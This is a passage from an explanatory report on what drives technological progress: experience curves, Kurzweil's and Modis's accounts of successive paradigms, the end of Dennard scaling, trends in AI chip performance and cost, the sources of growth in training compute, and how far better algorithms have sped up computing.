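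Economists can try to remove the effect of time by adding a time trend to the calculation. But if production grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative production is almost a straight line in time. Adding up past output also smooths out the good and bad years that might have helped separate the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time. Many combinations of a and b then fit about equally well, and small changes to the data produce large changes in the estimates.

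Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, avoided these problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The army ordered what it needed at the front, largely regardless of price. A War Department board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow exponentially.

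Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling throughout. Accumulated experience explains this better than current output does, but the passage of time could explain it equally well. To separate the two, the researchers needed many products with different production histories. They assembled three datasets, and the results below come from the 2020 version of the paper.

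| Data | Number of series | Fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, with time held constant | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. This is good evidence that producing more of something can make it cheaper, but by less than ordinary experience curves imply. Leaving out the time trend raises the estimated fall per doubling of experience from 14% to 16% in the labour data, and from 4% to 7% in the unit-cost data.

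The exact shares are less certain. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much of each product firms had made before the war, and other reasonable estimates raise the share due to time to as much as 70%. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is given its own time trend, although seven series are too few to rule it out. Products also differed widely in how much their costs responded to experience.

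"Time" here covers everything that did not depend on a product's own output. In the labour data it accounts for a fall of over 20% a year, far faster than most technologies improve in peacetime. Factories were adding machinery, which saves labour, and federal research was expanding quickly, but the researchers had no monthly research figures for each product. Experience is also broad, since a firm that sells more may spend more on research and have more practised workers, so the learning explanation overlaps with that of Bloom and colleagues. The factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, so the results may not apply to technologies such as solar panels, where new designs account for some of the progress.

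### Replacing one method with the next

Every method eventually reaches its limits, so a trend can outlast a method only if engineers find a successor. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on this pattern. He calls each method a paradigm and says its performance follows an S-curve. In his account, a new paradigm takes over when the curve flattens, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

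Kurzweil's main example is the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, which he plots for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and it was doubling every year by 2001.

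A series of S-curves doesn't always add up to an exponential. Suppose a new method arrives every ten years. If each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the overall trend grows tenfold per decade, or about 26% a year. If each raises the ceiling by the same amount, the trend is roughly a straight line. And if new methods take longer and longer to arrive, growth slows. We still need to know why new methods should arrive regularly and bring large enough gains.

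Kurzweil's answer is feedback, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In his model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do, which is V multiplied by spending, N:

V = c·W

dW/dt = k·N·V

Combining the two gives W a growth rate of c·k·N. If spending is constant, computing power grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth.

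This is Bloom and colleagues' equation with β set to 0 and spending in place of research effort. Their data on chips contradict that special case. If β were 0, an 18-fold rise in research effort should have raised the growth of chip density from 35% a year to 630%, but growth stayed about the same. The comparison isn't exact, because Kurzweil counts spending on computing rather than on research, and speed per dollar rather than density. Even so, his own figures imply that the growth rate only doubled between the 1960s and 2001.

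### The milestones of history

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the claim to the whole of evolution and technology. For milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, he plots the time until the next milestone against how long ago each one occurred. On logarithmic scales, the points form a nearly straight line. The gap shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil says the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources follow the same trend.

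The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled those lists, objects in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they cannot support this conclusion. Only one, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, came with dates for the whole period. Modis added the dates to another list, and a third consisted of his own guesses. He says that the other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was an average that Modis had made from thirteen of the others, so it was bound to largely agree with them.

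The chart has another problem that better lists would not solve. The gap between an event and the next one cannot be longer than the time from that event to the present, so long gaps can appear only in the distant past. Historians may remember recent events in more detail, and name as many from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on. If they do, the points will follow a straight line whether or not change has sped up.

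Kurzweil also says his law applies to all technology. The forum post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that he leaves out the many technologies that did not follow it. The cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected support this criticism, because some of the technologies showed no clear fall in cost.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that successive S-curves form a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until few were left to find. In his model, the waves are longest and largest in the middle of the larger curve and become shorter and smaller towards its end.

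When new methods replace old ones at ever shorter intervals, Kurzweil concludes that progress is accelerating, while Modis concludes that the technology is nearing its limits. To decide between them, we would have to measure how much each new method improves performance. If each still multiplies performance by a similar factor, progress is accelerating. If the gains are shrinking along with the intervals, Modis may be right.

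Modis's own forecasts have weaknesses too. His S-curve for the milestones of history had its midpoint close to the present, as such forecasts often do. About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. But Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and someone who counted the smartphone or deep learning might have reached a different result.

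### If investment stops growing

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when investment levels off. In the equation of Bloom and colleagues, constant research effort gives:

A = A₀·(1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

where g is now the growth rate of the technology at the moment effort stops rising. For chips this is (1 + 0.07t)^5, which keeps rising but ever more slowly in percentage terms. Wright's law likewise predicts slower percentage improvement once yearly output stops growing. In Kurzweil's model, constant spending on computing ends the acceleration but leaves ordinary exponential growth.

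The table gives the share of the original growth rate that would remain. The rows on production use the earlier example of solar panels, whose cumulative production doubles every three years. The row that divides the credit equally is based on the rough wartime result and on the assumption that the part due to time continues unchanged.

| Explanation | What stops growing | After 10 years | After 20 years |
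|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort (chips, β = 0.2) | Number of researchers | 59% | 42% |
| Production only | Yearly output | 30% | 18% |
| Half production, half time | Yearly output | 65% | 59% |
| Kurzweil's feedback | Spending on computing | 100% | 100% |

According to Modis's argument, if a technology is near its ceiling, growth will fall towards zero even while spending rises.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may already have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity. This effect would be hard to spot early in any single technology. In their model, chips would have 4.5 times as many transistors after five years of constant research effort as at the start, compared with 5.8 times if effort, by people or by AI systems, had kept growing.

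## Is computing hardware still improving exponentially?

AI chips deliver roughly 30% to 50% more computation per dollar each year, depending on the measure. That is exponential growth at about the pace of Moore's law, under which transistor counts rise by 41% a year. But smaller transistors no longer produce most of this growth. Chip designers have turned to specialised circuits, larger chips and lower-precision arithmetic, and they can't repeat some of these gains. Better chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in computation used to train AI models. The rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer.

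### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

Moore's 1965 prediction of repeated doubling, which he slowed to every two years in 1975, concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. For about thirty years, chips also became faster as they gained transistors, following a second rule. The engineer Robert Dennard observed in the 1970s that chips perform better as their transistors become smaller and more densely packed, according to *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024).

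Dennard's rule is to divide all of a transistor's lengths and its voltage by the same factor, α, so that the electric field inside it stays constant.

1. Each transistor covers 1/α² of its former area, so α² times as many fit on the chip.
2. The gate, the part that switches the transistor on and off, stores electric charge. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulation, so it falls to 1/α.
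3. The charge that must move at each switch is capacitance times voltage, which falls to 1/α². The current falls only to 1/α, so switching takes 1/α of the time and the chip's clock can run α times as fast.
4. A transistor uses power in proportion to C·V²·f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is clock speed. This falls to (1/α)·(1/α²)·α, or 1/α².

Each square millimetre holds α² times as many transistors, and each transistor uses 1/α² of the power, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers therefore got more and faster transistors without needing better cooling.

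The rule broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt. With supply voltages near one volt, leakage already used a large share of some chips' power. Current also leaked through the gate's insulation because it was only a few atoms thick.

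The table shows what happens when engineers double the number of transistors per square millimetre (α = 1.41), with and without a lower voltage.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Heat per mm² | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

At a fixed voltage, raising the clock speed doubles the heat with every generation. Clock speeds therefore levelled off at a few gigahertz. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per square millimetre rises by 41% per generation, so large parts of a chip must stay switched off. Engineers call these parts "dark silicon".

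### Doing more with each transistor

Manufacturers couldn't make a single processor much faster, so they put several on each chip. These processors, called cores, help only when a program's work can be divided among them. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast.

AI runs unusually well on many cores because it mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications don't depend on one another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, already had many small cores for this kind of work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia, the largest maker, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025.

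In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while the first tensor cores performed 64 of each. In Epoch AI's table of chip speeds, Nvidia's V100 performs 31 trillion operations a second on its ordinary cores and about 120 trillion on its tensor cores, using numbers of the same length. Both kinds of core are on the same chip, so the fourfold gain came entirely from design.

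Specialising chips for AI makes them less useful for other work. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than AI requires. Nvidia has cut so much 64-bit circuitry from its chips that AMD's best chip of 2025 does 64-bit arithmetic about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) found that GPUs had not become significantly more energy-efficient at 64-bit arithmetic in ten years, and concluded that the largest gains come from specialisation.

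Chips also need data to work on, and the speed of fetching it from memory has improved more slowly than the speed of arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. The rate at which its best data-centre chip could fetch data rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this rate has doubled only every 3.4 years since 2007, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.4 years. Each year, a program must therefore do about 32% more arithmetic per byte it fetches to keep the processor from waiting for data.

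Advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip, has kept transistor counts growing. Manufacturing equipment can print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips had almost reached that limit. By Nvidia's published specifications, its A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling about every two years. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, each roughly the size of the A100. The number of transistors per square millimetre only about doubled over those four years, which is half the pace of Moore's law. Nvidia got the other doubling by using twice as much silicon.

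*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) likewise reports that each new manufacturing process brings a smaller gain than the last. Moore gave a similar account of the years before 1975, when larger chips and clever design contributed more than finer lines did.

### The gain from shorter numbers

Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and shorter strings need less memory and simpler circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. Over the past decade, AI developers have learned to work with less precise numbers, moving from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. That change makes a chip four to eight times as fast, but there is little room for more because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values.

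Some of the most impressive claims about AI hardware depend on this change. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, a trend admirers call Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia compared a 2016 chip that performed 19 trillion operations a second with a 2024 chip that performed 20,000 trillion. But the older chip used 16-bit numbers and the newer one used 4-bit numbers. The newer figure also assumes that at least two in every four numbers are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. Dividing out those two changes gives the following.

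| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers a quarter as long | 4 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Faster arithmetic on 16-bit numbers | 132 |
| Total | 1,053 |

The remaining factor of 132 still amounts to growth of 84% a year, but the starting date inflates this rate, because tensor cores arrived the following year. Measured from the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, speed on 16-bit numbers rose about 21-fold between June 2017 and August 2025, or 45% a year.

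Estimates based on more chips disagree about the pace. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year, while Epoch AI finds 36%. Epoch's estimate covers chips from many companies and treats tensor cores as a separate series, so it leaves out the jump in speed that tensor cores produced. Del Sozzo and colleagues count tensor cores in the same series as ordinary cores, because the two compete for space on the chip. Their figure better describes the improvement that buyers of Nvidia's chips got.

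The 62% figure is less useful for forecasting because it includes the introduction of tensor cores, which can't happen a second time. It also includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, since Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016 and the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. Without another such change, designers could probably sustain a pace closer to the 36% and 45% figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because shortening numbers and joining chips together may soon bring diminishing returns.

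### Performance per dollar and per watt

Faster chips also cost more and use more electricity, so gains in the speed of a single chip overstate progress. The table gives recent estimates of computing performance per dollar and per watt.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit operations per dollar, Nvidia | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
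| 32-bit operations per dollar, Nvidia | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9 years |
| 16-bit operations per watt, Nvidia's fastest chips | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Computation per watt, leading AI supercomputers | To 2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Computation per watt, most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2023 | 31% | 2.6 years |

Epoch AI's estimate, in the first row, comes closest to measuring progress without the gains from using shorter numbers. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. It defines performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same performance.

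Twelve quarters is a short record, and growth was far from steady. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 90% confidence interval for growth over the full twelve quarters is 36% to 66% a year. However, a nine-year comparison also gives 49% a year, including the one-off gain from tensor cores. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance.

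Prices also reflect profit margins. By Epoch's figures, Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its own TPU v6e chip as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300. Google pays close to the manufacturing cost, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. If stronger competition forced Nvidia to lower its prices, performance per dollar would jump without any advance in technology.

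The Nvidia rows, which come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, slightly understate the improvement because the researchers didn't adjust prices for inflation. They also had to leave about a third of the chips out of their price estimates, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices and large customers negotiate privately.

Energy efficiency is improving at a similar rate. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a lower rate for whole machines, 34% a year. The last row of the table comes from *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), which covers the machines in the rankings of the world's supercomputers. The best efficiency among them rose from 4.5 to 65.4 billion operations per second per watt in about ten years. This growth is also exponential,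 but slower than the rate in Koomey's law, the older observation that computations per unit of energy double every 18 months.

Over the long run, memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, with a dollar buying only about 8% more bandwidth each year. Trained models often spend more time fetching data than calculating, so they may benefit less from new chips than the arithmetic figures suggest. But in the latest data, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether this will last.

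### How much of the growth do developers buy?

Training compute has grown much faster than any of these measures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the organisation updated in November 2026, puts its growth for leading language models at five times a year since 2020. The growth has three sources:

training compute = cost of the chips × speed per dollar × length of the training run

By Epoch's figures, speed per dollar multiplies by 1.49 each year and the length of training runs by 1.4. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by both factors leaves 2.4 times a year for spending on chips. The table applies these rates for three years to a hypothetical training run that starts at 10^25 FLOP and costs $100 million.

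| Source of growth | Factor per year | Factor over three years | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for chips | 2.4 | 13.8 | 54% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 2.7 | 21% |
| More speed per dollar | 1.49 | 3.3 | 25% |
| Total | 5 | 125 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms. After three years, the developer uses 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP on a run that costs about $3.8 billion. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, better chips would have raised the total to only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

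Longer runs also cost money, because they use up more of the chips' useful lives. Spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, and better chips account for the other quarter. Epoch's separate estimate that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year supports this split, since the growth in chip spending and run length together implies a factor of about 3.4.

The split is approximate, partly because the price data begin in 2023 and the other two series in 2020. If speed per dollar has grown by only 35% a year, a longer-run estimate that Epoch AI also uses, the share due to better chips drops to 19%. Epoch AI once estimated that training costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would reduce the share due to higher spending to 54%. But computation per dollar would then have to roughly double every year, faster than any estimate in the earlier table. The training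 totals are also uncertain because companies rarely publish them, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic says that public estimates for its Claude models have typically been too high.

In an earlier breakdown of the growth since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. This breakdown shows how developers built larger runs, but it can't separate progress from spending, because a faster chip usually costs more.

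OpenAI's growth suggests a similar split. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data centres' power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware accounted for only the remaining factor of about 1.3 a year.

### Limits on money, power and supply

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and use better ones for a shorter time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computation from a run of length L is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Epoch expects the longest runs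 to reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

Money is the largest source of growth, so a shortage of it would matter most. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion combined in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the expansion had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

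Companies in that position depend more on lenders and shareholders, who became nervous in the autumn. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices makes the next round of borrowing more expensive and would slow growth if it lasted, though it does not cancel orders for chips.

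Leading developers have so far increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Global sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the three companies' use grew fourfold a year and the world's supply 2.5-fold, a share of 25% would reach 100% in about three years, after which their use could grow no faster than the supply.

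Electricity may limit the supply of computing hardware. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects no more than that because grid connections are late and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are scarce. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can now support.

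The agency's projection implies that growth in AI computing will slow markedly. Three-quarters of the increase is equivalent to a constant draw of about 43 gigawatts, and Epoch AI puts the capacity of AI data centres in late 2025 at "tens of gigawatts". If, on that basis, AI's power supply tripled by 2030 and chips became 40% more efficient each year, total computing capacity would grow about 16-fold in five years, compared with nearly 100-fold at the recent pace of 2.5 times a year. Companies can avoid some of the delay by building their own power plants, but those also need scarce equipment.

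Memory and packaging limit the number of chips that manufacturers can finish. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. At that time, an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between supply and demand the largest he had seen in 25 years. Three companies make most of this memory. New factories can relieve such a shortage, but they take time to build, and scarcity raises prices in the meantime. In May 2026 Epoch warned that a "compute crunch" was probably near, because demand for AI output was growing faster than the capacity to produce it.

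We can use the rates from the worked example to estimate how fast training compute would grow if one or more of its sources stopped growing.

| What stops growing | Growth of training compute per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 times |
| Length of training runs | 3.6 times |
| Speed per dollar | 3.4 times |
| Money for chips | 2.1 times |
| Money for chips and length of runs | 1.5 times |
| Power supply and length of runs | 1.3 to 1.4 times |

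A lack of money, electricity or memory would sharply slow the growth in computing power but not end it, as long as developers could replace old chips with better ones. Only losing the supply of new chips would stop it. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. If TSMC's factories closed, developers would have to train their models on the chips they already had.

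## How much did better algorithms add before language models?

Better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, let developers get more out of existing chips. In several well-studied fields, they have sped up computing about as much as better hardware has. But algorithms for nearly half of the standard problems in computer science have improved little or not at all, and progress on the rest has mostly come in a few large jumps.

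### How an algorithm can beat hardware

Suppose a program has to put n names in alphabetical order. Bubble sort, one of the simplest methods, passes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which takes roughly n² steps. Merge sort splits the list into single names and merges them into ordered pairs, then fours, then eights. Each round of merging takes about n steps, and the ordered pieces double in length each round, so there are log₂ n rounds and about n·log₂ n steps in all.

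| Names | Bubble sort | Merge sort | Speed-up | Equivalent in Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | 100 | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion steps | 20 million steps | 50,000 | 31 years |

The last column assumes that hardware speed doubles every two years. At a billion steps a second, bubble sort takes 17 minutes to sort a million names, while merge sort takes 0.02 seconds.

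Switching to merge sort gives the whole gain at once, and it can't be repeated, because no method that sorts by comparing names can do much better than n·log₂ n comparisons. The gain also depends on the length of the list, n, whereas a faster chip speeds up short and long lists alike. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) gives the example of the Poisson equation, which describes electric and gravitational fields. On a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 points, better algorithms made solving it about 16 million times faster, the same factor as Moore's law gave over the same period. On finer grids, the algorithms contributed more.

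### Large gains for some problems, none for others

Earlier claims that algorithms improve faster than hardware relied on a few success stories. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) looked for a fairer sample in 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 "families" of algorithms, each containing those that solve the same problem, and calculated improvement rates for 110. They measured hardware progress by processors' scores on a standard speed test from 1978 to 2017.

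| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Sherry and Thompson measured progress from the first published algorithm, which was often a brute-force search that nobody could have run on a large problem. The huge rates therefore mostly mean that an impossible calculation became possible.

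Progress was also less regular than the yearly rates suggest. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One example is the problem of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 other researchers had cut this to about n. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain in five years. There has been no comparable gain since, because any method has to read all n numbers. Averaged from 1977 to 2019, the improvement is 93% a year, but that rate doesn't describe the progress in any particular year.

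Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s, but smaller shares in later decades. Sherry and Thompson could not say whether the share fell because algorithms had reached their theoretical limits, the easy ideas had run out, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods. Their data exclude approximate methods, which can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger, according to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026). Algorithms have improved less often in memory use than in speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) found no improvement in how memory use grows with problem size for nearly 80% of families.

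### Old software on new computers

We can separate software from hardware more directly by running old programs on new machines. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) did this for linear programming, which finds the best plan when all costs and limits are straight-line formulas. A company might use it to decide how much each factory should ship to each shop. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries.

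The researchers ran the best solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern PC to measure the gain from software. To measure the gain from hardware, they ran unchanged old code on that PC and on an 870-megahertz Pentium III from the earlier period. The last column of the table uses logarithms to divide the credit between software and hardware, as in the earlier breakdown of training compute.

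| Problem type | Hardware | Software | Total | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold | 57% |

The software figures cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. Even on the modern PC, the old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard benchmark. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those. If each unfinished problem is counted as taking the time limit, the software speed-up on the benchmark is 37-fold with a limit of one hour and 335-fold with a limit of one day. Koch and colleagues show that a heavy penalty for each failure can raise the speed-up above 8,000-fold.

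Older estimates vary even more. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from mixed-integer optimization software between 1991 and 2015, and a roughly 570,000-fold speedup from hardware. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of one leading solver and found an average speedup of only 68-fold. That figure is probably too low, because the older version solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit.

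Solver software also improved in jumps. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold speed-up from one version of a commercial solver to the next, when its developers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published the idea about four decades earlier, in 1958.

Other fields show a similar balance between hardware and software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's 2013 conclusion that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in areas including chess, Go and physics simulation. She considered her estimates optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test of programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all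 hold at once. Programs from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware.

### How closely progress follows computing power

Another study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), seems to attribute much more of the progress to hardware. It compared the performance of programs with the computing power they used. The middle column shows the share of the variation in performance that computing power alone predicts.

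| Field | Variation explained by computing power | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 49% | 246 Elo points |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 73–94% | Error about 0.3°F smaller |
| Protein folding | 87% | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 242-point lead has an expected score of about 80% against the weaker player. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same improvement, so exponential growth in computing produced linear progress. The protein result is weak because Thompson and colleagues found only five usable data points in about 200 papers.

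These percentages don't measure how much of the progress came from hardware, because algorithms improved over the same years. Suppose hardware and algorithms each add 20 Elo points every year. Performance plotted against the logarithm of computing power would be a perfect straight line, and computing power would "explain" 100% of the variation despite causing only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power. They also point to experiments in which weather forecasters improved their predictions by running a model for longer. Those experiments show that computing power helps, but not how much of the past progress it caused.

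The percentages can be misleading. In chess, better algorithms must have contributed far more than the 12% of variation that computing power left unexplained. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. According to a later test that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single PC from 1994.

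The strength of Go programs is less closely tied to computing power, perhaps because some algorithmic gains were so sudden. In 2006, developers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. Programs became much stronger without a matching increase in computing power.

### When better theory doesn't speed up practice

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm that solves a famous problem about linear programming. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method in 1979, mathematicians had known how to solve any linear program in "weakly polynomial" time, meaning that the running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of its numbers. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture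 is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers could increase the number of arithmetic steps as well as make each step slower.

The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", so the limit on how many steps it takes depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Natura (2026) had noted in February that such an algorithm would settle a question on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of major open problems.

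This doesn't necessarily make solvers faster, because the guarantee concerns the worst case. Planners still widely use the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented nearly 80 years ago. It moves between corners of the region of allowed plans until no neighbouring corner is better. Mathematicians have constructed problems on which versions of it take exponentially many steps, but users don't seem to run into them. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," Huiberts said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). Solvers also usually store every number in 64 bits, so the length of the numbers hardly varies.

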